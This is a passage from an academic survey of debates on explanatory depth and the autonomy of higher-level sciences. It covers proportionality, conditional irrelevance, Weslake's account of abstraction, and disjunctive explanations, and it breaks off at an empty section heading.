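Franklin-Hall argues that preferring stable explanations does not bring us back to a sensible level of explanation. The long disjunction seems less stable than "red" alone because it needs all the background conditions of its parts. The link between red and pecking requires light, and the link between food and pecking may require moving air to carry the smell. But one can write these conditions into the cause, as in "red in good light, or food in moving air, and so on". The result satisfies (a) and (b), covers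 every possibility and needs no background conditions, which makes it as stable as a law of physics, but it is nearly useless as an explanation. She concludes that interventionists need some further limit on which variables are allowed, based either on which properties are natural or on human interests, and she finds neither option easy to defend.

### Blanchard's reply

Blanchard thinks that interventionists can prefer red to scarlet without having to prefer the long disjunction to red. On the interventionist view, the aim of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red rather than not red" is strictly more informative than "scarlet rather than cyan". It includes everything the second contrast tells us, since changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red, and it also tells us about all the other colours.

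The disjunction is not strictly more informative than "red". We learn from it that the pigeon would not have pecked if the target had been a different colour and nobody had fed or tickled the pigeon, but not that changing the colour alone would have been enough, as we learn from "red". The disjunction is compatible with the pigeon having pecked because someone tickled it, in which case a green target would have made no difference.

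Blanchard therefore limits exhaustivity to alternatives that exclude one another, as the colours of a single target do. A target can be red whether or not anyone tickles the pigeon, so covering both colour and tickling does not make an explanation better. He then adds a principle of specificity, under which an explanation is worse if it suggests interventions that would not have changed the outcome. The disjunction suggests that preventing a tickle might have stopped the pecking, even though nobody was tickling the pigeon.

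His other example works the same way. Suzy breaks a window with a rock travelling at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than "3.8 rather than 2" because it covers the other speeds. It is also better than "either a rock faster than 3 metres per second or a bomb" because there was no bomb to remove.

This is a good answer to the charge that interventionism recommends nearly empty causes. It even puts some pressure on Weslake, because Blanchard argues that accounts based on generality, including his, do favour the disjunction, which covers more possible cases of pecking. (Weslake's rule against redundant parts, which he uses on L4, is meant to prevent this.)

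It does less to show that a higher-level explanation can be better than a complete physical one. In the pigeon's case, the counterpart of complete physics is the full list of shades, not "scarlet or cyan". The list covers every colour accurately, so exhaustivity gives no reason to prefer "red" to it. The preference has to come from part (b) of Woodward's principle. Blanchard says "red" describes the dependence more elegantly and parsimoniously, but Weslake has already declined to count simplicity as an explanatory virtue.

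Proportionality also can't be used to rank every pair of explanations. Franklin-Hall separates explanations that describe the same cause more or less finely from explanations that also describe the mechanism between cause and effect. One can explain a car's acceleration by the driver's foot on the pedal, or by the pedal together with the workings of the engine. Proportionality doesn't determine which of these is better, and the explanation that includes the engine answers more w-questions. The molecular explanation of P′ both describes the gas's initial state more finely and follows the molecules through their collisions. Proportionality is at most a reason to object to the finer description of the initial state.

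### Causes that only change the chances

The pigeon example is unusual because red guarantees pecking and other colours guarantee its absence. Most causes outside physics only make their effects more or less likely. Kinney (2019), in *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations*, argues that for such causes it is not generally true that a more proportional cause gives a more abstract explanation.

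His example, from *Getting the Details Just Right* (2018), is a smoker named Jones who develops lung cancer. We can say that Jones got cancer because he is a smoker, or because he smoked a certain number of cigarettes. To see how proportionality treats these two explanations, suppose, using invented figures, that interventions make half of a population non-smokers, a quarter light smokers and a quarter heavy smokers, and that their chances of lung cancer are 1%, 10% and 20%. The average chance is then 15% among smokers and 8% across the population.

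The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a post by Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, describes a way of measuring proportionality in such cases, which Pocheville and colleagues proposed in 2017. It is based on mutual information, the average amount by which learning the state of the cause reduces our uncertainty about the effect. If an effect has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

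H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit. Before we know anything about a person's smoking, the uncertainty about cancer is H(0.08), or 0.402 bits. Learning whether the person smokes reduces it by

H(0.08) − [½ H(0.01) + ½ H(0.15)] ≈ 0.057 bits

Learning which of the three groups the person belongs to reduces it by

H(0.08) − [½ H(0.01) + ¼ H(0.10) + ¼ H(0.20)] ≈ 0.064 bits

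So the more detailed cause is the more proportional one, and the more abstract explanation is worse by this measure. Whatever the figures, merging categories can never increase mutual information, and it leaves the amount unchanged only if the merged categories give the effect the same probability. All shades of red make the pigeon certain to peck, so merging them loses no information, but this only makes the abstract cause as proportional as the detailed one. Light and heavy smokers differ in their chances of cancer, so merging them reduces the mutual information. In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) also use information theory and conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous.

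Kinney proposes to choose the level of detail by what the information is worth to someone with a decision to make. In his example an insurance agent, Smith, is deciding whether to sell Jones a policy. Suppose the premium is $1,000 and the policy pays out only if Jones gets lung cancer. With the same invented chances, Smith's expected profit in dollars is:

| Jones is | Chance of cancer | If the payout is $20,000 | If the payout is $8,000 |
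|---|---|---|---|
| a non-smoker | 1% | 800 | 920 |
| a light smoker | 10% | −1,000 | 200 |
| a heavy smoker | 20% | −3,000 | −600 |
| a smoker of either kind | 15% | −2,000 | −200 |

With a payout of $20,000, Smith should refuse every smoker, so it is worth paying to find out whether Jones smokes, but not how much. With a payout of $8,000, she should refuse a smoker if she doesn't know how much they smoke, but accept a light smoker. A quarter of the people she sees are light smokers, and each is worth $200 to her, so finding out how much people smoke is worth an extra $50 per person. On Kinney's account, "he is a smoker" is the better explanation for Smith when the payout is $20,000, and the explanation that mentions how much Jones smoked is better when it is $8,000.

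Kinney's account explains well why people often leave details out, but it cannot give Weslake the advantage he wants, which is one that does not depend on anyone's interests. Kinney openly denies that there is a right amount of detail independent of those interests. The calculation also shows only that the detailed explanation is no more valuable to Smith than the simple one, not that it is worse. When the payout is $20,000, the number of cigarettes is worthless to her, but it does her no harm if she gets it free. To conclude that the detailed explanation is worse, Kinney has to add that an explanation should contain nothing its audience regards as worthless.

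Woodward replied to Kinney and Lombrozo in a comment on The Brains Blog. He accepted that people often trade accuracy for simplicity, but said he had been thinking of cases in which almost nothing is lost. For a thin gas, the temperature and other macroscopic variables preserve practically all the molecular information relevant to the pressure. The gas case is therefore more like the pigeon case than the smoker case, and Kinney's argument does not show that the gas law is less proportional than the molecular explanation.

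### Woodward on conditional irrelevance

Woodward's later paper, *Explanatory autonomy*, revises proportionality in response to these criticisms. Woodward gives up part (b) because of a case from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which two values of a cause lead to the same effect. Suppose, for instance, that

Y = X² − 25X + 72

Both X = 3 and X = 22 give Y = 6, but it would be absurd to fault the equation, or the claim that Y is 6 because X is 3, merely because X could have been 22. The new principle requires only that an explanation represent as fully as possible what the effect depends on. By this standard, "red" is still better than "scarlet or cyan". The principle also counts against Franklin-Hall's disjunction, because combining the parts into a single cause hides the fact that one can interfere with them separately. For example, a blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding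 to red but not to tickling.

Without part (b), however, the principle no longer ranks "red" above the full list of shades. Woodward accepts this and holds that proportionality permits us to use the coarser variable but does not require it.

The permission comes from a relation he calls conditional irrelevance. One set of variables is irrelevant to an effect conditional on another set if both make a difference to the effect, but the first makes no further difference once interventions have fixed the second. For example, the exact shade of the target affects whether the pigeon pecks, but if we keep the target red, changing its shade has no effect. Similarly, moving the molecules of a gas around can change its pressure, but almost never does if its temperature and volume stay the same.

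This condition is stronger than multiple realizability because it requires all, or nearly all, of the lower-level states that produce a given higher-level state to have the same effect. If half the molecular arrangements at a given temperature and volume led to one pressure and half to another, temperature would still be multiply realizable, but the gas law would be useless. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who remark that without this sort of irrelevance, one would have to model the quarks to model a bulldozer.

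Conditional irrelevance also varies with the explanandum. Given a gas's temperature and volume, the quantum mechanics of its molecules is irrelevant to many things about it, but physicists need quantum mechanics to explain its specific heat, the energy it takes to warm the gas by one degree. Conditional irrelevance is also often only partial. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain affect behaviour even when we hold the psychological facts fixed. If so, an explanation that combines the two will be better than a purely psychological one. *Autonomy generalised* develops conditional irrelevance into an account of autonomy that covers laws and dynamics as well as causes, and allows autonomy to be partial.

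Conditional irrelevance corrects Weslake's discussion on one point. Physics would imply everything about the gas whether or not the molecular details mattered to its pressure. Conditional irrelevance distinguishes these two situations and explains why a science of gases is possible only when the details don't matter. But the irrelevance of the details is itself modal information, and physics implies it too, as Woodward agrees, so the molecular explanation does not lack it.

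Woodward concludes that the gas-law explanation would be no worse than the molecular explanation, even if we could produce the latter. He doesn't claim that it would be better, and fundamentalism allows that it is no worse. Woodward uses "autonomy" for something weaker than Weslake does, and he argues that the stronger claim is not worth pursuing. He thinks we should instead ask how creatures with our limitations can explain so much without knowing the microscopic details.

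Woodward supports this by questioning the intuition behind Weslake's first premise. He has no firm view on whether an economist's explanation of a financial market would be better than one from particle physics if somebody could produce the latter, and he doubts that anyone else's view deserves much trust. He also warns that the argument proves too much. Even if explanations from completed physics turned out to have fewer free parameters than their higher-level rivals, we should not stop preferring fewer free parameters when we choose between the theories we have.

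The warning is not effective against Weslake, because he keeps invariance as a measure of depth, even though it ranks physics first. He concludes only that there must be another measure as well. The doubt about intuition is more serious for him, because he supports autonomy partly by its fit with scientific practice. Scientists only ever choose between explanations that somebody can give, so their preference for the gas law is weak evidence about which explanation would be better for someone who also had the complete molecular one.

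## Abstraction as the range of possible systems an explanation covers

If the molecular explanation of P′ already implies everything that the gas law implies about the gas, the gas law must have some other advantage. Weslake thinks the advantage is that the gas law fits a wider range of possible gases. The molecular explanation combines the laws of mechanics, which apply to every gas and much else, with a list of 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. A gas fits this explanation only if every one of its molecules has exactly the position and momentum listed.

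### Laws and whole explanations

Weslake defines abstraction as the degree to which a whole explanation applies to a range of possible situations. An explanation applies to a system when the system is in the state described by the explanation's particular component and obeys the generalization in its general component. Scope and invariance, by contrast, concern only the generalization.

| Kind of generality | What has it | What it consists in | Which explanation of P′ has more |
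|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | a generalization | the range of possible systems to which the generalization applies | the molecular one |
| Invariance | a generalization | the range of changes to the system under which the generalization still holds | the molecular one |
| Abstraction | a whole explanation | the range of possible systems to which both components apply | the gas-law one |

Let S(p) be the set of possible systems that fit the particular component, and S(g) the set that obey the general component. The explanation covers the systems in both sets, S(p) ∩ S(g), so it can never cover more than S(p). Fundamental physics has the widest S(g) of any science, but if the particular component of an explanation lists every molecule's position and momentum, its S(p) is extremely narrow. Weslake calls such an explanation "hyperconcrete", a word he borrows from Alan Garfinkel.

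A physicist cannot avoid this by dropping the list. Lugg, defending reduction in *Putnam on reductionism*, pointed out that the laws of particle physics do not by themselves imply that the peg will stick in the board's round hole. One also has to describe a certain configuration of particles, which the laws do not require. Similarly, deducing a gas's pressure depends on having some facts about its container.

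The word "abstraction" can mislead because it usually means leaving out details, which does not always widen an explanation's range. Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, gives the example of a sphere that moves in a straight line without spinning. One set of equations describes both the sphere's motion and its spin, which is set to zero, while another omits spin. Haug takes the two sets to apply to the same spheres, and thinks the second explains the sphere's position better because spin is irrelevant to it. The two sets are equally abstract by Weslake's definition, so any advantage the second has does not come from abstraction in his sense.

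### Two particles and three units of energy

Weslake gives two conditions under which an explanation from another science is more abstract than one from fundamental physics:

- It applies in every possible situation in which the fundamental explanation applies.
- It also applies in some possible situations in which the fundamental explanation does not.

These are easy to check in a system much smaller than a gas. Suppose a sealed box contains two particles, A and B, which share 3 units of energy, and each particle can have only a whole number of units. There are four possible microstates, written with A's energy first: (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,0). The box is actually in (1,2). Someone lets all the energy pass into a drop of water, which warms by one degree per unit and so ends up three degrees warmer.

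One explanation is that A had 1 unit and B had 2, and that each particle warmed the drop by a degree for every unit it had. This explanation covers one microstate. Another is that the box held 3 units in total and that the drop warmed by a degree for each. This explanation covers all four microstates, so it is more abstract.

The explanation that cites the total also covers a fifth possible system, a box filled with a continuous fluid that contains no particles but also holds 3 units of energy. The drop would again warm by three degrees. No explanation that cites A and B can cover this system.

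Under Weslake's conditions, one explanation is more abstract than another if it covers every system the other covers and at least one more. Applying them does not require counting the systems. The resulting ordering is partial, so some pairs of explanations cannot be ranked. Suppose the box had been in (2,1), and we wanted to explain why the drop warmed by at least two degrees. "A had at least 2 units" would explain it, and so would "the total was 3". Only the first covers (2,0) and (2,5), and only the second covers (0,3) and (1,2), so neither is more abstract than the other. Both are less abstract than "the total was at least 2".

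Weslake doubts that anyone will find a measure that would fill these gaps, because an infinite number of possible systems typically fit an explanation. A referee pointed out to him that the difficulty is to justify a measure, not to define one. For instance, a molecule can have infinitely many speeds between 0 and 100 metres per second, and just as many between 0 and 200. The first range is half as large as the second if we measure by speed, but a quarter as large if we measure by kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. Nothing about the molecule makes either of these the right way to measure a range of possibilities.

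Lewis and Belanger (2015), in *The generality of scientific models*, agree that the number of cases a model covers is a poor guide to its generality, but argue that measure theory, the mathematics of lengths and volumes, gives a natural way to quantify generality within a local space of possibilities. If they are right, some of the unranked pairs could be ranked. Weslake does not need this measure, because the molecular and gas-law explanations are already ranked.

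Weslake also cites a technical problem that Sober raised in a footnote. "If P then Q" seems more general than "if A then B" when A is one of several ways to realize P, and B one of several ways to realize Q, because more things have P than have A. But "if P then Q" is logically equivalent to "if not Q then not P", and "if A then B" to "if not B then not A". More things lack B than lack Q, so by the same reasoning "if A then B" seems more general. This is awkward for anyone who ranks generalizations by how many things satisfy their if-clauses. It seems less awkward for abstraction, because a whole explanation includes the claim that the system has P as well as the law. The explanation covers the same systems, those with both P and Q, whichever way the law is written.

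### Which possible systems count

An explanation's range has to include possible systems, not just actual ones, for the same reason as with the two neural circuits. If every cylinder of gas in the universe but one disappeared, the gas law would explain the pressure in the last one just as well as before. Scientific models tend to have a form that suits this definition of range. As *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* points out, a biologist's model specifies what will happen if a system meets certain conditions, but not where or how often anything in nature meets them.

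Weslake includes systems that the laws of physics rule out in the range, so abstraction concerns all logically possible systems, not only physically possible ones. He includes them because some explanations do not depend on what the fundamental laws are. The ideal gas law holds whether molecules obey Newton's mechanics or quantum mechanics, and at most one of those can be the true theory of our world. If the actual laws require everything to consist of particles, the box of continuous fluid is physically impossible, but the explanation that cites the total energy would still be correct for it.

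If only physically possible systems counted, a physicist could match the range of the higher-level explanation with a disjunction, by describing the box as being in (0,3) or (1,2) or (2,1) or (3,0). The higher-level explanation has the wider range because it also covers the fluid, which is physically impossible.

Weslake argues that his conditions hold whenever the variables of the higher-level explanation supervene on those of the fundamental one and are multiply realizable by them, provided that some possible realizers are physically impossible. Supervenience ensures that the higher-level explanation applies to every possible system the fundamental one covers, and multiple realizability ensures that it applies to others as well. Since he thinks both relations are common, he concludes that autonomy is pervasive.

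Including every logically possible system makes it harder, however, to guarantee that the higher-level explanation applies wherever the physical one does. The gas poses no difficulty, because its pressure is nothing more than its molecules' impact on the walls. But some philosophers think it is logically possible for a creature to match a human being particle for particle and yet feel nothing. If they are right, a complete physical explanation of why somebody winced would also apply to this creature, but "because it hurt" would not. The psychological explanation would then not be more abstract, because it would miss some systems that the physical one covers, even though it would also cover others that the physical one misses. A defender of psychology's autonomy who wants to use Weslake's argument therefore needs a form of supervenience that holds in every logically possible case.

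### The trade-off with invariance

A more abstract explanation is not necessarily better overall, since Weslake thinks one has to weigh abstraction against scope and invariance. The two equations for gases show how an explanation can be more abstract but less invariant. For a mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin in 50 litres, van der Waals's equation and the ideal gas law give pressures that differ by only about 0.03%. The explanation that uses van der Waals's equation is deeper in invariance, but it must also cite two constants that are specific to nitrogen, so it doesn't cover a mole of helium in the same conditions. The explanation that uses the ideal gas law does cover the helium, which makes it deeper in abstraction.

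Weslake thinks it is a contingent fact that scientists can gain so much abstraction while losing so little invariance. To see the alternative, suppose that in the toy case each unit of B's energy warmed the drop by two degrees, while each unit of A's still warmed it by one. The four microstates would then warm the drop by six, five, four and three degrees, in the order listed above. An explanation that cited only the total energy would be useless, because what Woodward calls conditional irrelevance would be missing.

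Weslake's main evidence that our world is not generally like this is that other sciences exist. Physicists can also explain part of the difference using renormalization group methods, which show why many microscopic details don't affect how a system behaves at larger scales. Weslake suggests that the sciences form a continuum, from physics at the bottom, which maximizes invariance, to the social sciences at the top, and that each has its own norms for weighing invariance against abstraction.

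### Genes and traits

Weslake restricts his claim to ideally complete explanations, an idea he models on Peter Railton's "ideal explanatory text". He does not claim that the explanations scientists now give, or even those they will give at the end of inquiry, are related in the way his conditions require. He accepts Potochnik's point in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived* (2010) that many of them are not.

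Potochnik argues that lower-level explanations seldom cite the full set of properties on which a higher-level property supervenes, because scientists in lower-level fields choose the properties that suit their own investigations. Suppose you put a dollar bill into a vending machine and get a candy bar. The physical basis of this economic exchange includes more than your parting with the bill and acquiring the candy. If a marooned explorer throws away her cash just as her companion hands her the last candy bar, she isn't buying it. The physical basis of a purchase also includes how similar bills circulate, how the machine normally works, on whose behalf it operates, and facts about you, such as your ability to enter into agreements. No physicist has any reason to put all of that into one explanation.

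Her main example is the evolution of traits. Population geneticists explain a trait by how genotype frequencies changed from generation to generation, while evolutionary ecologists explain the same trait by how the environment favoured organisms that had it. An organism's phenotype, meaning its observable characteristics, does not supervene on its genes alone, because it also depends on the environment and sometimes on other organisms. So the ecologist's explanation may not apply everywhere the geneticist's does.

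Phenotypic and genetic models each apply to some systems that the other doesn't. A single phenotypic model can explain when in the life cycle reproduction begins in a vast array of species, although different genes affect the timing in each. The model still has to include what makes one timing fitter than another. A single genetic model can explain how an advantageous trait that depends on two genes will spread, whatever feature of the environment makes the trait advantageous, but it has to include the genetics. The two explanations overlap in the same way as "A had at least 2 units" and "the total was 3", so neither is more abstract.

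Potochnik concludes that such explanations have different types of generality, and that the purpose of the research determines which type is appropriate. For example, humans have large brains for their kind, and an evolutionary ecologist will want to know what advantage these gave our ancestors, while a developmental biologist will want to know how they grow. An explanation that covers more cases because it leaves out selection will not help the ecologist.

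Weslake replies that both the genetic and the phenotypic explanation leave out much microphysical detail, so each can still be more abstract than an ideally complete physical explanation. This answers the objection as far as autonomy goes, because autonomy is a claim about fundamental physics. But it leaves his continuum with less support than he suggests. Two explanations can both be more abstract than the physical one even if they can't be ranked against each other. The two explanations of the drop's warming, for example, are both more abstract than an exact description of the particles. Abstraction therefore often cannot settle disputes between neighbouring sciences, such as whether a neuroscientist or a psychologist has the deeper explanation of a decision.

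### Sex ratios, bridges and pegs

Weslake argues that abstraction best explains why autonomy is true. Weslake also points to kinds of explanation that philosophers already found puzzling, in which scientists seem to explain something well by ignoring most of its causes.

An equilibrium explanation shows that a system would have reached its final state from many different starting points. The standard example is the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Every animal in the next generation will have one father and one mother. Suppose that 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young. Each male has eight on average, and each female has two. A couple who have a son can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren from him as from a daughter. If a tendency to have sons is hereditary, it will spread, and males will become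 less scarce. When males are in the majority, the same reasoning favours daughters. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal. Fisher's argument requires some assumptions, including that mating is random, that couples differ in the mix of sons and daughters they have, and that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

A complete causal history of one population would start from its actual sex ratio and trace every mating and birth, so it would apply only to populations with that history. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio also applies to populations that started with too many males or females. Weslake thinks this wider range is what makes Fisher's explanation better. He thinks this advantage shows that David Lewis and other causal theorists are mistaken if they hold that leaving out causal details can improve an explanation only for practical purposes. He sees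 the same advantage in the cosmological theory of inflation, on which a burst of very rapid expansion would have produced a universe like ours from many different starting conditions.

Comparing Fisher's argument with a full register of births would be unfair because the register, like a bare record of which molecule hit which, contains no laws. It should instead be compared with a history that includes the laws of physics.

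Geometric explanations combine facts about shape or arrangement with ordinary empirical facts. In the eighteenth century, the city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas, and nobody managed to walk across each bridge exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler explained that walkers use one bridge to enter an area and another to leave it, so any area where the walk neither starts nor ends must have an even number of bridges. At most two areas can therefore have an odd number. In Königsberg, one area had five bridges and the other three had three each, so the walk was impossible.

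This explanation covers every route anyone could have tried, bridges made of any material, and even worlds with different laws of physics, as long as the bridges connect the land in the same pattern. By Weslake's definition, it is far more abstract than an account of one walker's steps. However, it also shows what the impossibility depends on. If the city had demolished any one of the bridges, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. Jansson and Saatsi would say that this information makes the explanation deeper, as they do with the strawberries, so Königsberg does not by itself show that range adds depth.

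Putnam's peg is another geometric case, and a clearer one for Weslake, because the lower-level explanation includes the laws of physics. Haug quotes Putnam's remark that the explanation from shape, size and rigidity would be correct whether the peg consisted of molecules or of "continuous rigid substance". Weslake agrees and concludes that this explanation holds in every possible world with the same basic laws about rigid bodies, even if its laws of physics differ from ours.

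Haug uses the same peg example to argue that the geometric explanation is better because it includes only the properties that matter, not because it covers more systems. It includes properties such as the length of a side and the diameter of a hole, and leaves out others, such as the kinds of bonds between atoms and the angles between them. He thinks this would be an advantage even if there were only one way to build a rigid peg, so that the geometric explanation covered no more systems than the atomic one. Weslake agrees that the geometric explanation has an advantage, but the example cannot show which of them is right about the reason, because that explanation both leaves out the atoms and covers more systems.

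Some questions need an abstract answer. Weslake takes an example from Batterman in which someone gradually loads a stiff ribbon of steel until it buckles. We might want to know exactly how this ribbon buckled, but more often we want to know why ribbons like it buckle, and an explanation that applies only to this ribbon does not fully answer that question. The example supports part of Weslake's definition of autonomy, that there are contexts in which abstraction is the salient dimension. It gives weaker support to the claim that the abstract explanation is deeper, since the two explanations may answer different questions.

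### Idealized models

Weslake thinks that abstraction also helps explain why scientists use models they know to be false. Strevens gives several examples. According to Boyle's law, a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume. The standard explanation of the law ignores the long-range forces between molecules and treats the molecules as infinitely small, so they never collide with one another. Biologists often assume infinitely large populations, and economists assume perfectly rational people. Weslake argues that a model that omits or distorts such details may gain a lot of abstraction and lose very little invariance. Weslake also cites the chemist Roald Hoffmann, who argues that rough qualitative models can improve chemists' understanding in a way that precise computations do not. Weslake takes this to be an objective advantage, not just a matter of which model chemists find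 easier to grasp.

Omitting a detail is a better way to widen a model's range than distorting it. A model that leaves out the size of the molecules applies to molecules of any size, whereas one that makes them infinitely small applies, strictly speaking, only to gases with infinitely small molecules, which do not exist. The second has a wide range only if it can apply to gases approximately. The main example also depends on approximation, because no real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly. If an explanation had to be exactly true of a gas to apply to it, the gas law would not apply to the gas that the molecular explanation describes, and so would not be more abstract than that explanation. Allowing approximation is reasonable, and Hitchcock and Woodward also allow it, but Weslake does not specify how much to allow, and an explanation's range depends on this.

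### Putnam, Kitcher and Strevens

Weslake traces the basic idea of abstraction to Putnam, though he rejects Putnam's claim that abstraction always takes priority for some explananda. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, also connected explanation with generality. He held that scientists explain by using the same patterns of argument repeatedly, which reduces the number of types of facts we must accept as brute. But a more abstract explanation need not reduce that number. Weslake adds that the gas case would require two explanations of the same thing, one more unified than the other, and that Kitcher's way of ruling out explanations that run in the wrong direction seems not to allow this.

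Strevens's theory is the closest to Weslake's, because Strevens also considers the generality of whole explanations and counts possible systems. Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, describes the theory as balancing a commitment to representing causal influence with a commitment to abstracting from details that are too specific. Strevens uses abstraction to determine which causes are relevant, namely those that make a difference to whether the explanandum occurs. He therefore thinks that idealized models are harmless because the details they distort make no difference, and that omitting a causally relevant detail can never make an explanation more powerful. Weslake thinks that it sometimes can, if the gain in range is large enough. Weslake also keeps abstraction separate from relevance, so an explanation of a gas's pressure that omits the positions of the molecules can be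 deeper in one respect even if those positions are fully relevant, as Sober insists.

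## Disjunctive explanations and other cheap ways to gain range

If an explanation is deeper when it fits more possible systems, adding an "or" looks like an easy way to deepen it. "The gas was at 300 kelvin or today is Tuesday" fits every gas at 300 kelvin, plus every other gas on Tuesdays. Weslake considers two explanations that gain range this way, one about planets and one about the gas, and responds to them differently.

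### Planets and gases under one law

Tonight's configuration of the planets follows from their earlier positions and momenta together with Newton's laws. Weslake imagines joining the description of those positions and momenta by "or" to a description of the state of some chamber of gas, and joining Newton's laws by "or" to the ideal gas law. He calls the resulting gerrymandered law L4. An explanation that uses L4 seems more general than one that uses Newton's laws alone, because it seems to apply to gases as well as planets, but no account of depth should count it as deeper.

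Taken literally, the L4 explanation doesn't explain E. If we know only that the planets were in P or the gas was in a certain state, then even if both laws hold, we can deduce only that E is true or the gas has a certain pressure. One could restore the deduction by asserting P outright and joining the laws with "and", as Hitchcock and Woodward did with stones and gases. But then the explanation as a whole covers only systems whose planets are in P, so it is no more abstract than before.

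Disjunctive explanations are more troublesome when every alternative leads to the same result. In Franklin-Hall's example, the cause is that the pigeon either saw red or was tickled, and so on. This cause does lead to pecking, and it covers more possible cases than "the target was red". McDonald considers such causes perhaps the most intractable objection to the view that causation is essentially proportional.

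Weslake's remedy is to add a condition on abstraction, that depth requires the greatest generality consistent with explanatory non-redundancy. When we are explaining the planets, the part of L4 about gases is redundant. He doesn't define redundancy, but refers to Strevens and to Hitchcock and Woodward, who he thinks in effect take the same position.

### Defining redundancy

If "redundant" just meant "adds range without adding depth", the condition would be circular. Hitchcock and Woodward avoid this by testing whether the extra part helps us answer any more w-questions about the system we are explaining. From the law that joins stones to gases, we can work out what various gases would do, but we learn nothing new about what would change the stone's falling time.

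They apply the same idea to a puzzle that Hempel and Oppenheim raised in a 1948 footnote. We can deduce Galileo's law approximately from Newton's laws, and also from the conjunction of Galileo's law and the Boyle-Charles law. Only Newton's laws explain it, because they imply that a different law would have held if the earth had had another mass or radius. No change to a variable in the conjunction would make Galileo's law false. We can apply this test without a prior opinion about depth, so using it to exclude L4 is fair.

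It does not exclude the pigeon's disjunction. Someone could tickle this pigeon, and the part about tickling implies that it would then have pecked even at a green target. To call that part redundant, we need a reason why red and a tickle don't belong together the way scarlet and crimson do.

The wording of a disjunctive explanation can't be what makes it defective. Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, points out that we could hide the disjunction in "red or green" by coining the word "gred" for it. And "red or orange" contains an "or" but covers a fairly unified range of colours.

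Strevens calls the missing unity cohesion, and his theory looks for the causal model that best combines it with generality and accuracy. He suggests that fundamental physics might determine which causal processes are alike. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, finds this hopelessly optimistic. Suppose Suzy throws a rock through a window. She could instead have thrown it so hard that it missed but broke the sound barrier, and the boom would have shattered the glass. Hall thinks that learning this would not deepen our explanation of the actual breakage. He adds that two slightly different throws could break a window in these very different ways, so we have to compare whole processes and not just how they begin.

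Hall proposes that processes are alike when grouping them together helps us organize our causal knowledge. He illustrates the value of good organization with a sequence of numbers that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. It looks baffling until one writes it in rows of four and sees that the columns are the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes. We then understand the sequence better, without having learned any special sort of new information about it.

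This proposal is awkward for Weslake because he wants the gas law's advantage not to depend on anyone's limitations. Someone who could spot the pattern in the unbroken sequence would not need the columns. If redundancy depends on how limited minds organize their knowledge, then so does abstraction. Hall also mentions features that sound less subjective, such as how unified and informative the resulting causal generalizations are, but says that a proper theory of all this has yet to be worked out.

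Rubenstein offers a more objective definition, on which a property is cohesive if it is a single connected region of a space. Colours form such a space, in which some are closer together than others. Red is one connected region of it, "red or green" is two separate regions, and "red or tickled" is not a region of any such space. Where a space has only a few separate points, cohesion can mean not skipping any. On a five-point political scale, "far left or centre left" is cohesive but "far left or centre" is not. Like "red or tickled", the particular component of L4 is not a region of any such space, because no single space contains both arrangements of planets and states of a gas.

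Scientists rely on these spaces for reasons unrelated to ranking explanations. To find out how a neuron responds to colour, they record its firing rate for a limited number of colours and draw a simple curve through the results. Infinitely many curves fit the data, and which of them is simple depends on how they arrange the colours.

So redundancy can be defined without assuming the desired verdicts about depth. A fundamentalist may still ask where the similarities come from, since Rubenstein doubts that they follow directly from the structure of fundamental physics. Rubenstein tentatively suggests that they come from laws, such as those that link colours to light and visual systems, or political views to voting. What counts as similar would then depend partly on the other sciences. A fundamentalist might object to that, but it doesn't assume that those sciences' explanations are deeper.

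### Listing every microstate

The other easy way to gain range is to explain the gas's behavior with a disjunction. The general component of the explanation is still the laws of mechanics, but the particular component now says that the molecules are in one of the physically possible arrangements that fit the gas's macroscopic state, and lists them all, instead of giving the actual one. The list is infinitely long, but Weslake is comparing ideally complete explanations, so he can't object to its length. The explanation covers the same physically possible gases as the gas law does, just as a list of four microstates covered every way for two particles to share three units of energy.

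The non-redundancy condition is little help here. Deleting an alternative from a disjunction strengthens the claim, unlike deleting a superfluous part from a conjunction, which weakens it. The list is therefore less informative about the molecules than a description of their actual arrangement. If the other arrangements on the list are redundant, it is hard to see why the temperature and volume aren't redundant too, since they leave open exactly the same possibilities.

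Cohesion doesn't exclude the list either. We can treat each arrangement as a point in a space with six dimensions for every molecule. If the molecules are point-sized and their total energy is fixed, we can get from any arrangement on the list to any other by small changes, without leaving the list. So the list is a single connected region, as red is.

Weslake replies instead that the list is less abstract than the gas law. The explanation that uses the list includes one particular theory of mechanics, so, unlike the gas law, it doesn't cover physically impossible gases that obey a different theory.

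Weslake concedes that some higher-level explanations may lack this advantage, and that any that lack it are explanatorily equivalent to a disjunctive physical explanation. We would still prefer the higher-level explanation, but he denies that this preference reflects a difference in explanatory virtue. The preference need not be merely practical, though, because the higher-level explanation may have advantages in confirmation. Abstraction would still explain why both are better than an explanation that cites a single exact microstate.

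The concession may apply to few cases. Explanations that cite chemical bonds are an obvious place to look for examples, because bonds depend on quantum mechanics. But bonds would presumably survive a slight change in the strength of the electric force, so these explanations would also cover systems that our laws rule out. Still, the concession shows how much Weslake's account depends on such systems.

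### Clarke's parallel explanations

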